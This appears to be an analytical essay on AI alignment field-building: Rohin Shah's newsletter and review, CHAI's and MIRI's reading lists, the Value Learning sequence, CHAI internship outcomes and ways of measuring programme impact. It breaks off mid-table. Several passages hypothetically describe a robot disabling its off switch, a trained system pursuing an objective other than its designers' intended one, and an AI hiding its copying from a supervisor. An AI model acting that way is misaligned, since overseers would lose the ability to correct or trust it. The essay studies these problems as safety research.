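The written review, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, drew on about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. According to the review, nearly everyone in the AI safety community accepted one basic argument: AI systems more capable than people won't necessarily treat people well, so we should have a good technical reason to expect that they will, and we don't yet have one. People in the community disagreed about much else, including whether catastrophe was likely.

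Shah left authors and organisations out of the text so that readers could judge arguments without relying on trust in whoever made them. He arranged the topics by their connections and warned that the order didn't reflect importance. He listed the topics he had barely covered because he hadn't been following them: interpretability (understanding how a trained system works inside), uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy. He gave little or no space to papers that mainly improved a numerical score. In the short version, he gave decision theory one sentence, saying that there had been work on it but he hadn't followed it very much.

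The talk was based on the review but went from problems to proposed solutions. The table gives its main structure.

| Problem | Approaches Shah described |
|---|---|
| Designers can't specify exactly what they want | Assistance games; learning from demonstrations or evaluations; building an AI that is motivated to help |
| People can't teach an AI to do better than they can judge | Training it to approximate what people would conclude after a very long time to think |
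| Supervisors can't tell why an AI acted as it did | Making sure the supervisor knows everything the AI knows |
| Training may produce a system with a different objective | Searching for situations in which it behaves badly, and training it on those |
| An AI may still try to cause harm | Penalising large effects on the world; restricting it to answering questions; isolating it |

He illustrated the third problem with an AI that has to write a new novel and copies passages from five books in a library. The result reads well, and a supervisor would have to search the whole library to discover the copying. A supervisor who knew what the AI knew would see at once where the sentences came from.

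He illustrated the fourth with noughts and crosses. A search for programs that play the game well may find one that itself searches through possible moves. That program could have learned to look for three in a row, which works in noughts and crosses but loses badly at Connect Four. Similarly, a neural network might pursue an objective that matched its designers' wishes during training but differed from them afterwards. This can happen even if the designers have specified what they want perfectly, so solving CHAI's main problem would not prevent it.

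Assistance games are therefore one of several answers to one of the five problems on this map. Shah gave their drawbacks right after their advantages. Besides the computation they require, he cited a theorem that inferring preferences from behaviour is impossible in the fully general case. He added that the real world is only one case, so the task there is "merely very, very difficult".

The map didn't include adversarial examples, although he had highlighted them in issues 1 and 62. He thought adversarial examples, safe exploration and uncertainty all seemed relevant, but couldn't say where they fitted. A newcomer who relied on the talk would have thought adversarial examples marginal, even though the database had 55 entries on them.

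Shah divided the field up differently elsewhere. In an earlier podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, he went through it organisation by organisation. He and Ben Cottier wrote a post that mapped the field's disputed hypotheses and the relations between them, which CHAI publicised in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). People who read only the newsletter would have seen the same research mostly one paper at a time, under headings Shah chose.

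### Why selection was not an evaluation

In 2021 Shah asked readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He said that doing so would be a mistake even for someone who deferred to him completely, because he was often wrong about how important a piece of work was by the standards of his own understanding of alignment.

Shah could leave a paper out because he hadn't seen it, couldn't follow it, thought researchers already knew its main point, or would have had to criticise it harshly, and readers couldn't tell which reason applied. Highlights stood at the top of each issue, and most summaries came with the opinion of a well-read researcher. A student choosing a research topic, or a funder with little time, could understandably mistake a highlight for a recommendation and a paper's absence for a sign of weakness.

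In a comment under issue 69, Shah said that he had almost included a critical review of Russell's book, to present both sides, but left it out because he couldn't understand it. His best guess was that the reviewer thought superintelligent AI would never exist. He said that if the review made only that objection, with no new arguments, he wouldn't have included it anyway, because the field had already heard it more than enough. Another reader replied that the review contained an error and that Shah had been right to leave it out. People who received the issue by email didn't see this exchange and had no reason to suspect that he had considered the review.

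In 2019, a reader asked for an annual summary of the most important papers. Shah suggested starting from someone else's yearly literature review and looking up its best papers in the database. He said this would give the reader a second view of what mattered and might turn up a paper on agent foundations that Shah had never summarised.

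## CHAI's reading lists and the open problems they named

CHAI published its *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* more than a year before the first public issue of the newsletter. The bibliography sorts books, courses, papers and blog posts into 14 categories and gives each entry a priority from 1 (highest) to 5. Readers could hide entries below a priority they chose. Many entries have a comment of a sentence or two, but the comments are unsigned, even one that calls a paper "My favorite paper on safe exploration". Unlike readers of the newsletter, users of the bibliography therefore knew only that an opinion came from CHAI, not whose it was.

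### What the bibliography contains

The first three categories cover what a researcher should learn before starting: mathematics, introductory machine learning and the main current methods. CHAI also planned a category on cybersecurity but hadn't filled it. General reading on AI risk comes next, followed by seven open technical problems, then cognitive science and moral theory.

| Open problem | What it involves | Entries rated 1 | Entries rated 2 |
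|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Designing AI systems that don't resist when people redesign them or switch them off | 0 | 2 |
| Foundational work | Developing theory for reasoning about highly capable systems before they exist | 1 | 8 |
| Interactive AI | Keeping people involved in a system's decisions while it operates | 1 | 2 |
| Preference inference | Building systems that learn what people want | 2 | 6 |
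| Reward engineering | Designing objectives that still produce good behaviour as systems become more capable | 1 | 7 |
| Robustness | Building systems that cope with new conditions, mistaken goals and faulty code | 4 | 9 |
| Transparency | Enabling people to understand how a system reaches its results | 2 | 8 |

A student who set the threshold to 1 would see 24 entries. Eleven concern the open problems, and another nine are standard machine learning material, such as Andrew Ng's lectures and Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. CHAI evidently expected newcomers to learn ordinary machine learning as well as the arguments about AI risk.

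The bibliography is undated. Its latest entries are from 2016 and include the off-switch paper, which appeared on 24 November that year, so the Timelines estimate of about December is plausible. CHAI could have listed its own paper before releasing it, so the bibliography may be slightly older.

There is little evidence of later versions. Pablo Stafforini's online catalogue lists CHAI's *Annotated bibliography of recommended materials* with the date 2021, but the entry's abstract describes the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's views on a wealth tax, so the date is weak evidence that CHAI revised the bibliography. A student who used the 2016 version in 2020 would have missed four years of research, including the papers on large language models that were by then changing the field.

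### How the bibliography takes positions

CHAI said that its categories overlapped and that their order didn't imply a hierarchy, but its definition of corrigibility favored one view of the problem. It gave the example of a cleaning robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't then clean the house, and added that corrigibility "may be a special case of preference inference". This is the reasoning behind the assistance game: a robot that learns what people want will also learn when they want it to stop.

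In its issue on Russell's book, the newsletter covered Ryan Carey's objection that people need an off switch most when the robot has learned the wrong thing. Someone persuaded by Carey would look for a shutdown mechanism that works even when inference has failed, while someone persuaded by CHAI's suggestion would work on better inference. A newcomer would have read CHAI's view in the introduction to the topic, before reading any of the papers.

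The priority ratings don't favour CHAI in the same way. Of the 11 entries rated 1, the top priority, under the open problems, only the original assistance-game paper came from CHAI. Three are blog posts by Paul Christiano and two are MIRI papers. CHAI gave its own off-switch paper a 2, the same as MIRI's paper on corrigibility, so a student who looked only at entries rated 1 would find nothing under that heading. Russell's textbook also got a 2.

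One of Christiano's top-rated posts proposes "approval-directed agents", which differ from the robot in an assistance game. The robot in an assistance game chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[U(*a*)],

where U is again what the action is worth to the human. An approval-directed agent instead maximises

E[A(*a*)],

where A is the rating that the human would give the action after considering it at length.

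Suppose a robot mistakenly expects that disabling its off switch would serve its owner well, but knows that the owner would object even after long thought. The robot in the assistance game may disable the switch. The approval-directed agent will leave it alone, because it can act on its forecast of the benefits only if the owner would find that forecast convincing. If people could judge every action perfectly, the two rules would lead to the same actions. Because they can't, the approval rule limits the system to what a person can evaluate. Christiano's ALBA proposal, also rated 1, tries to raise that limit by increasing the system's abilities in stages.

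MIRI's abridged paper on logical induction, also rated 1, is much further from CHAI's own research. It is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to prove or disprove. For example, someone who can't compute the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10% probability to its being 7. The paper treats such probabilities as prices at which imaginary traders can bet. A reasoner meets the paper's standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his co-authors showed that meeting this standard implies many other desirable properties. CHAI included such work on the grounds that theory might reduce the need to learn about dangerous systems by trial and error.

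These ratings show that CHAI's list was broader than its own agenda, but they aren't independent assessments of MIRI's work. Andrew Critch co-wrote both of MIRI's top-rated papers. He had taken leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI, according to Timelines, and became CHAI's first research scientist in 2018. The compilers may have rated the papers highly in part because Critch was nearby to explain them.

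The bibliography also gave newcomers a different picture of the field than Shah's 2020 review later did. Of the 53 entries rated 1 or 2 under the open problems, 23 (43%) are on robustness or transparency, and 10 (19%) are on preference inference or corrigibility, the subjects closest to the assistance game. Shah's review barely covered adversarial examples or interpretability, which are central to robustness and transparency.

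The general reading on AI risk differed from Shah's views too. CHAI gave top priority to three works: a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing, an essay by Yudkowsky and most of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Shah later found that the Bostrom/Yudkowsky account of AI risk was common, and CHAI's list may have helped keep it so.

### MIRI's bibliography of 2015

MIRI (2015) had released an annotated bibliography nearly two years before CHAI's. Nate Soares wrote it to accompany MIRI's research agenda and six supporting papers, one for each topic on the agenda. He put the references within each topic in a good order for learning. CHAI grouped its entries by type, such as course materials, published articles and blog posts, and used the priorities to guide readers.

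| MIRI's topic | Main question | Closest category in CHAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | Foundational work |
| Idealized decision theory | What makes one choice better than another, for an agent that reasons perfectly? | Foundational work |
| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason about consequences it hasn't had time to work out? | Foundational work |
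| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a more capable successor whose actions it can't predict? | Foundational work |
| Corrigibility | How can people correct a system that has reasons to resist? | Corrigibility |
| Value learning | How can a system learn what people value? | Preference inference |

Four of MIRI's six topics fit into one of CHAI's seven. MIRI had no separate topic for interactive AI, reward engineering, robustness or transparency, and it didn't design its bibliography to teach ordinary machine learning. MIRI said its topics were not the only ones relevant to alignment, so leaving a subject out did not mean rejecting it.

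MIRI and CHAI were both uncertain about what future AI systems would look like. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* treated this as a reason to develop general concepts that might apply to any design. CHAI concluded that researchers should understand current methods well, because these had already produced surprising results. The strength of each argument depends largely on whether advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the time. The later success of large neural networks favours CHAI's advice, though it doesn't settle whether MIRI's theoretical questions also need answers.

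MIRI's agenda and CHAI's bibliography also placed corrigibility differently. In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein discussed it under "error-tolerant agent designs", apart from the section on specifying values. A student who began there would have learned to treat correcting an AI and teaching it values as separate problems. CHAI's bibliography encouraged students to consider whether solving the problem of teaching values would also solve the problem of correction.

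### The Value Learning sequence

Shah's *Value Learning* (2018–19) is closer to a taught course. It has 18 posts in three parts, each written for readers who have read the earlier ones. Other people had already written most of the posts in the first part, and Shah put them in order and connected them with his own explanations. He assumed some knowledge of machine learning but none of value learning, and advised readers to try to disprove each argument until they understood it.

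The sequence begins with "ambitious" value learning, which means inferring from human behaviour a utility function that a very capable AI could safely maximise. A utility function gives every outcome a number according to how good it is. Shah set out the usual argument for taking this approach:

1. People won't be able to exploit an AI much more intelligent than they are, because it would find and fix any weakness first.
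2. An agent that nobody can exploit must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function.
3. Maximising a utility function that is even slightly wrong can be catastrophic.
4. People therefore have to give the AI the right utility function, or one close enough.

The first part of the sequence explains why behaviour alone can't reveal the right function. Let R be what a person wants and p the way the person turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

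π = p(R).

Suppose a person always picks the best action for a reward function R. Someone who wanted the opposite, −R, and always picked the worst action would behave identically. For example, someone who eats crisps every evening may want crisps and choose well, or want to avoid them and choose badly. Watching for longer doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The AI needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and if that assumption is wrong, it may misjudge what they want.

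In the second part, Shah questioned whether a very intelligent AI must pursue a goal at all. He accepted that its behaviour would be consistent with maximising some utility function, but so is any behaviour, because one can define a function that gives 1 to the history in which the system does what it actually does and 0 to every other history. The second step of the usual argument therefore can't be used to predict whether an AI will seek power or resist being switched off. A calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but doesn't protect itself so that it can keep calculating.

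Shah still expected that people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are economically useful. But if that is a choice and not a mathematical necessity, researchers can look for useful designs without long-term goals. A critic in the comments was about equally pessimistic about both kinds of system, since systems without goals have their own problems and may lack some advantages of goal-directed ones. One advantage is that researchers have a better theoretical understanding of goal-directed systems. Shah agreed that the weaker understanding of the alternatives was their biggest drawback.

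The third part covers "narrow" value learning, in which an AI learns people's preferences about particular tasks and intermediate goals. It includes another Christiano post that CHAI had rated 1 in its bibliography. Since the AI doesn't start with a complete account of what people value, it needs continuing feedback. Shah compared this to driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Nobody could plan every turn of the wheel in advance, but a driver who can see the road can correct small errors as they happen.

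Feedback alone isn't enough, because an AI that always maximises its current best guess about what people want has a reason to disable the system that would change that guess. Planning with uncertainty about human preferences, as in an assistance game, removes this reason. But the designers still have to include the true preferences, or something close to them, among the possibilities the AI considers.

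A student taking this course would therefore have learned to doubt ambitious value learning while still accepting much of the assistance game. Shah's views had changed in a similar way. He entered the field thinking the problem was to find the right utility function, worked on inferring the values of people with unknown biases, and then became less enthusiastic about that work. In the sequence's conclusion, he called it somewhat misnamed because many of its ideas applied to other approaches, and he asked readers to treat his strongest claims as impressions rather than settled beliefs.

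### Who sent readers to the lists

Links from other websites are the main public evidence of how the reading lists spread. Victoria Krakovna's *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016), a list on the Future of Life Institute's website, links to CHAI's bibliography twice. The page is dated February 2016, six months before CHAI opened, but Krakovna clearly updated it later, since it includes several papers from 2017. The page's date therefore doesn't show when she added the links.

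Krakovna's own list included the assistance-game and off-switch papers. She recommended CHAI's bibliography as a general collection and specifically for safe exploration, changes in the data a system encounters, adversarial examples and interpretability. She had left these subjects off her list because she considered them less neglected. Her link is therefore good evidence that she found CHAI's bibliography useful for mainstream machine learning problems, but it provides little evidence that the bibliography spread CHAI's own approach.

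The bibliography also reached people outside alignment research. *AI Ethics & Implications*, a resource page from the Psychology of Technology Institute, lists it without comment between Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a guide from the Future of Life Institute. Elsewhere the page lists *Moral Machines* and a 2012 paper on making machine learning models interpretable, both of which CHAI had rated 1. The book was well known, but the paper was more specialised, and whoever compiled the page may have found it through CHAI. Copying entries from a reading list can be better evidence of using it than linking to it, but the compiler could easily have found this paper another way.

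There is clearer evidence that people used the sequence. Talks.cam's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019) announced a meeting of a Cambridge engineering group on 13 February 2019, ten days after Shah published his conclusion. The speaker, Adrià Garriga Alonso, asked people to read the introduction and first part beforehand, and he set aside the first half hour for anyone who hadn't finished. He described ambitious value learning as the traditional research agenda in AI safety and said that Shah was challenging it. At least one organiser had therefore understood the argument and assigned it to others, though the notice gives no attendance figures.

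In May, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019) reported that Shah had also answered questions about the sequence at the AI Safety Reading Group. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* linked to the sequence too. Because Shah took part in both, they are better evidence of his efforts to promote the sequence than of independent demand for it.

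Some interest lasted much longer. LessWrong lists the pages that link to Shah's opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, and one of them is a March 2024 strategy curriculum for MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Other links come from later posts in Shah's own sequence, so a simple count would include his own citations of the post. A reader who had promoted the concluding post on the site commented under it that the sequence had changed their thinking about alignment "quite a bit". This comment is more informative than the links because it reports a change of view, which links cannot establish, but it comes from one person who liked the sequence enough to promote it.

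Links and citations can also miss people who used a reading list, so a shortage of them is weak evidence that nobody did. Researchers usually cite the paper they read and have no reason to mention the list where they found it. Under Soares's post *MIRI’s technical agenda*, a reader about to start a computer science degree at Oxford said the bibliography was exactly what they had wanted. According to another comment there, a Future of Life Institute document on research priorities cited all seven of the other papers in the series but not the bibliography.

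### AGI Safety Fundamentals

Richard Ngo, one of the newsletter's early writers, later designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, which became a standard route into the field. Participants read a few articles each week and discussed them in groups with a facilitator. Like *Value Learning*, the curriculum had a fixed order, but it introduced the whole field instead of following one line of argument. CHAI's bibliography was also broad, but students had to choose among dozens of entries and study them alone.

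The course format also makes influence easier to measure. Organisers know who applied, took part and finished, and can ask participants about their views before and after the course. At best, CHAI could count visits to its bibliography, without knowing whether a visitor had read any of the papers. Participants still chose to apply, so the selection effect remains.

The curriculum's greater prominence doesn't prove that courses work better than lists. It appeared several years after CHAI's bibliography, when more people wanted to enter the field and more introductory writing was available. Ngo had also summarised papers for the newsletter, which may have helped him choose the readings. But he volunteered because he was already interested in alignment, and he could have learned the literature without writing summaries.

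## CHAI internships and what the interns did next

CHAI used its bibliography to recruit its first interns. In a joint call for summer 2017, which MIRI (2017) posted on 11 February, CHAI and MIRI asked each applicant for a one- or two-page research proposal and recommended the bibliography as a source of open problems. Daniel Filan, a PhD student at CHAI, said he was interested in the topics under four of its headings: foundational work, corrigibility, preference inference and reward engineering. Andrew Critch offered to supervise work on any open problem in the bibliography.

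### How the internship works

The organisers of the 2017 programme saw it as an experiment. They warned that supervisors would guide research but wouldn't teach the subject. They expected most of the successful applicants to have or be working towards a PhD, or to be exceptional students with publications or projects to show.

By 2023 CHAI had a longer selection process. A forum post from that autumn, *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13*, reproduces the full announcement, which describes four stages:

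1. CHAI reviews applications for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability.
2. Applicants who pass the review take an online programming test.
3. Mentors interview the candidates they might want to work with.
4. Mentors make offers, and a candidate with several offers chooses among them.

Each intern then spends 12 to 16 weeks on a project under a PhD student or postdoc. CHAI prefers interns to come to Berkeley, where it pays $5,000 a month, but it also accepts remote interns and pays them $3,500. In its call for the 2021 cohort, CHAI (2020) said interns would also join its weekly seminars and annual workshop, and a project might lead to a workshop or conference paper. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, most projects now lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. That page is an AI-generated summary on an effective altruism website,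 though its figures for pay and internship length match the 2023 announcement.

How interns get their projects has also changed. In 2017 every applicant had to propose one. In 2023 applicants could send a cover letter instead, and CHAI said most interns arrived without a specific project and joined a mentor who already had an idea. Interns today are therefore more likely to spend their three or four months on a problem that someone at CHAI picked, which gives mentors more influence over their first alignment research.

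### Mentors and topics since 2017

The table compares the 2017 call with the one for 2026. The recent mentors and topics come from an undated CHAI list, which gives the number of mentors as seven but names ten.

| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | Two from CHAI, three from MIRI, and Critch, who belonged to both | Ten on CHAI's list |
| Topics | Assistance games, preference inference, corrigibility, agent foundations | Generalisation, interpretability, probabilistic reasoning, human–AI cooperation, recommender systems, healthcare |
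| Length | About 12 weeks from early June | 12 to 16 weeks, with a flexible start |
| Place | San Francisco Bay Area | Berkeley preferred, remote possible |
| Support | Basic living expenses | $5,000 a month, or $3,500 if remote |

MIRI's agent foundations work is no longer on the list, but the ideas behind the assistance game remain. Mark Bedaywi studies the obstacles to building agents that serve a user whose preferences they don't yet know. Ben Plaut trains systems to recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or hold back. Other mentors work on topics far from CHAI's original agenda. Sidhika Balachandar studies how to build healthcare models when outcome data are missing or biased. In 2024 CHAI also offered a policy internship, in which students would turn policy goals into technical requirements and technical concerns into policy (CHAI, 2024).

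CHAI's public image lagged behind these changes. The person who posted the 2023 announcement added that CHAI researchers worked on interpretability and the robustness of large language models, and said this might not be obvious from the center's website.

The interns' own projects also suggest that the programme did more than train people in assistance games. CHAI's directory, *Our People*, has biographies of 12 of the 13 interns of 2021, written around the time of their internships, and none mentions assistance games. Four of these interns worked with the PhD student Adam Gleave, three on how AI systems learn or represent rewards and one on defending agents against adversaries. Neel Nanda worked with Filan on how neural networks are organised internally. Assistance games returned in later cohorts, when Lukas Berglund worked on a benchmark for them and Charlie Griffin, Leon Lang and Andrew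 Garber each worked on extending the theory.

### The interns of 2021

In May 2021 CHAI (2021) announced its largest cohort up to then, with 13 interns and three collaborators, all mentored remotely. The table covers the 13 interns and is based on CHAI's directory and, for Thomas Woodside, the profile *Thomas Woodside* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. A dash means that these pages contain nothing relevant, but they may be incomplete.

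| Intern | Earlier involvement in alignment or effective altruism | Later work or study |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael Albert | Directed an effective altruism group | Planned a trading internship, then graduate study in machine learning |
| Carlo Attubato | – | – |
| Joseph Benton | – | Planned a PhD in statistical machine learning at Oxford |
| Pavel Czempin | – | PhD at the University of Southern California; second CHAI internship |
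| Yawen Duan | Directed Effective Altruism Hong Kong | – |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | – | – |
| Erik Jenner | Wanted a career that would help AI go well | PhD at CHAI from 2022, on alignment |
| Lauro Langosco | Helped run an effective altruism group and an alignment reading group | – |
| Michelle Li | – | Two years at the self-driving car company Waymo; PhD at CHAI from 2024 |
| Yulong Lin | – | – |
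| Nathan Miller | – | – |
| Neel Nanda | Worked with alignment researchers at Oxford and DeepMind | – |
| Thomas Woodside | Ran AI safety reading groups at Yale | Research at the Center for AI Safety, then a fellowship at CSET |

Four of the 13 interns in the table (31%), Czempin, Jenner, Li and Woodside, went on to research in alignment or a closely related part of AI safety. It is unclear from Albert's and Benton's plans whether they did, and the pages list no later position for the other seven. The share could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 100%, which is too wide a range to be much use for judging the programme.

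The true figure is probably well above 31%, because CHAI rarely updates the biographies of former interns. Nanda's biography still lists him as working at CHAI. Jenner has two entries, and the older one lists him as a master's student, although he has been a PhD student at CHAI since 2022. If he had done his PhD elsewhere, the directory might well have only the older entry, and he would count among the unknowns.

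The directory thus records later careers much better for people who return to CHAI than for people who leave. Three of the four interns with known alignment work returned, Jenner and Li as PhD students and Czempin as an intern. This imbalance could make the internship look mainly like a way to recruit for CHAI, even if most former interns did alignment research elsewhere.

### The interns of 2017 and 2018

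CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine people but gives the next step for only two: Beth Barnes had accepted a position at DeepMind, and Chris Cundy had started a PhD at Stanford. These are impressive destinations, and CHAI offered them as examples, so they can't be taken as typical of the other seven.

The directory fills in some of the rest:

- Cundy's research at Stanford was on making sophisticated AI systems reliably do what people want.
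- Dmitrii Krasheninnikov came back to CHAI, and at the time of his biography he was there for the third time.
- Alex Turner returned as a research fellow in 2022 and then joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind.
- Steven Wang became a research engineer at CHAI.
- Barnes moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and Matthew Rahtz became a research engineer at DeepMind. The directory doesn't say what either of them worked on.
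- Aaron David Tucker, James Drain and Jordan Alexander have no entry.

Cundy, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Wang make four of nine, or 44%. Counting Barnes and Rahtz for their jobs at AI companies would make six, or 67%, but such jobs aren't necessarily in alignment.

Whether someone counts as working on alignment can also depend on when the survey is done. Wang was an engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, and CHAI announced that he was leaving for a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich. A survey in 2020 would have counted him as working on alignment, but one in 2022 would have counted him as a student, without showing whether he meant to return.

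Rahtz gave the most direct evidence that the internship could change how someone saw the field, writing that he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". He was already familiar with machine learning research. In the newsletter's first public issue, Shah had recommended his post on reproducing a paper. But CHAI chose the quotation for the top of its announcement, and Rahtz didn't say there which research he had come to value or why.

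### Why success rates mislead

The internship has a selection effect on both sides, because CHAI picked people with good grades, research experience and programming skills, and the programme attracted people who already cared about the subject. CHAI's assistant director addressed a post about the 2020 internship to students interested in technical AI safety and said that CHAI relied on word of mouth (martinfukui, 2019, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*). Word of mouth mostly reaches people who know someone in the field.

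The biographies support this. Six of the 13 interns in 2021 mentioned earlier alignment work, or a commitment to effective altruism or to making AI go well. Among the earlier interns, Barnes had co-founded a student society at Cambridge concerned with the long-run future, and Wang had become interested in AI safety through the 80,000 Hours career guide. Interns had some reason to stress such interests on CHAI's website, but people don't usually run a reading group or a society just to put it in a biography.

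Many people also passed through several programmes. Nanda had spent the year before his biography appeared with various alignment groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and DeepMind. If CHAI, FHI and DeepMind each counted him as a success, their combined total would count him three times. Cundy worked at both CHAI and FHI. The route often began earlier, with a course. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, most respondents from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next.

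People whom CHAI turned down could apply to other programmes. FHI offered paid internships of at least two and a half months, in which students had worked on topics close to CHAI's, such as inferring rewards from behaviour. In 2018 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality ran a free summer programme. *AI Summer Fellows Program* (colm, 2018) advertised it as practice in alignment research with MIRI's staff.

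A programme's success rate can be a poor measure of how many researchers it adds. Suppose a programme takes 20 people who are already determined to work on alignment, and 16 of them later do, a success rate of 80%. If 15 of the 20 would have done so anyway, the programme has added one researcher. Now suppose a second programme takes 20 good students who have never considered the subject, and six go into it, a rate of 30%. If one of them would have done so anyway, the second programme has added five researchers.

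MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 that 80% of the people who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. MATS is selective, so this figure could reflect its training, its selection of participants or both.

### What a before-and-after figure adds

A better measure subtracts the people who were already in the field. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* does this for the 2022 run of its course, which grew out of Ngo's curriculum. BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, and estimated from application forms that 18 of those 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later it searched for them online and surveyed them, and found 123 working on AI safety more or less full time. It gives this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

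BlueDot Impact used everyone it had accepted as the denominator, so it counted people it couldn't find as not working in the field. This cautious choice avoids the problem with CHAI's directory. BlueDot also subtracted the 18 people who already had jobs in AI safety, who would otherwise have looked like successes of the course.

But the rise from 5% to 36% is the effect of the course only if nobody else would have entered the field in those two years. Let A be the share working in the field after the course, N the share who would have been working there at the same date without it, and B the share before it. The effect is

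A − N,

whereas a before-and-after comparison gives

A − B.

The two are equal only when N = B. For this course, N was almost certainly higher than B, because 85 of the 105 people who moved into AI safety had said when they applied that they wanted to. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career. If none of those 20 would have moved without the course, the effect is 31 percentage points if none of the 85 would have either, about 18 points if half of the 85 would have, and 6 points if all of them would have.

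BlueDot Impact recognised this and counted only the 20 as people who would be doing something else without the course. It credited the course with helping the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. Even the figure of 20 may be slightly too high, because BlueDot Impact first says that "most of" them would not be in the field without the course, but counts all 20 in its conclusion. They had also applied for a course on AI alignment, so they were not a random group of students, whatever career plans they had stated.

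At roughly £440 a student, 342 places cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Neither figure includes any value from helping the 85 start sooner, or shows whether the people who moved did useful work.

Events outside the course could also have raised the figure. BlueDot Impact wrote in its report that graduates now had far more opportunities in AI safety. Some of these people would have found jobs in the growing field even without the course, but a before-and-after comparison includes all of them in the course's effect.

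### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Comparing interns with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to separate the effect of training from that of selection. Suppose a programme scores every applicant and accepts the top 20. The applicants ranked 20th and 21st are probably much alike, but only one of them gets a place. If many more applicants just above the cutoff later work on alignment than applicants just below it, getting a place probably caused the difference.

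The comparison would show the effect of a place on borderline applicants, which may differ from its effect on the strongest. It would also measure the internship against whatever the rejected applicants did instead. If several of them went to FHI, a small difference might mean that both internships were good. This is still the useful comparison for a funder deciding whether to pay for one more place at CHAI, since rejected applicants do have those alternatives.

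CHAI would have some trouble comparing borderline interns with applicants who just missed. Individual mentors choose their interns, partly for how well they fit a project, so there may be no single ranking. Mentors could instead record the candidate they would have taken next. The small cohorts are a harder problem. If seven of ten borderline interns went into alignment, and six of ten applicants who just missed also did, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 42 points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 180 people in each group. At 13 interns a year, CHAI would need 14 years, even if every intern were a borderline case.

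CHAI's announcements of its 2017, 2018 and 2021 cohorts don't include the number of applicants or what happened to those it turned down. BlueDot Impact could more easily compare accepted and rejected applicants, because it had 108 applicants in 2022 who received no offer and had already asked all of them for a CV and their career plans. Its report doesn't include their later careers. If 25% of the 108 now worked on AI safety, the gap between them and the accepted applicants would be 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the course had turned away the weaker applicants, part of that gap would come from selection, but BlueDot Impact could reduce this effect by comparing people with similar experience and plans.

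## Measuring readership and usefulness

CHAI's interns can be traced through their job titles and biographies, but most of the newsletter's readers are known only by their email addresses. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah listed five possible benefits of the newsletter. It could tell technical researchers about work outside their own subfield, help newcomers learn without a mentor, improve the field's reputation, improve his and CHAI's reputation, and be of some use to subscribers outside the field. He considered the first benefit the most important and the most uncertain, and he counted the last as zero. The reputational benefits alone would not have justified his time. By his standard, the main thing to measure is whether alignment researchers read the newsletter and learned from it.

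### Subscribers, opens and clicks

Shah published mailing-list figures in April 2019 and April 2021. The click counts below come from multiplying his percentages by the number of subscribers.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Opens per issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | About 4% |
| People clicking a link, per issue | 89–133 | About 98 |
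| People clicking, per 100 opens | 20–30 | About 10 |

The number of people opening each issue roughly doubled, while the number following a link stayed near 100.

Shah wasn't worried about the lower open rate. He expected some people to lose interest and stop opening the emails without unsubscribing. He had also suggested in 2019 that the keenest readers had subscribed first. The totals fit either explanation. If the original 450 readers all kept opening the newsletter, the 1,554 people who joined later added 500 opens, a rate of 32%. If 100 of the original readers had stopped, the later subscribers' rate was 39%. Telling the two explanations apart would require figures for each subscriber. Shah had these in 2019 but wrote that he didn't care enough to do the analysis.

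The open counts are also rough. Mailing services usually count an open when the reader's email program loads a hidden image, so the counts miss people who block images and include people who close the message at once. Early in the pandemic, the newsletter's open rate alternated between under 20% and over 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah did not know why. A fault in delivery or counting seems more likely than such large, repeated swings in readers' interest. The figures also leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, or listened to the podcast.

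Clicks are even harder to interpret. By 2021 Shah was writing more summaries that could replace the original paper, and he covered fewer items per issue. Readers may have clicked less because the summaries told them enough or because they had lost interest. Click counts for individual links would help distinguish the two. If short entries still attracted as many clicks as in 2019 and only the long explanations attracted fewer, the explanations were probably replacing the papers. But Shah published only averages, so the fall in the click rate is poor evidence that the newsletter had become less useful.

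### How people found the newsletter

In the first year, more than half of the growth came in seven weeks.

| Between issues | New subscribers | Shah's explanation |
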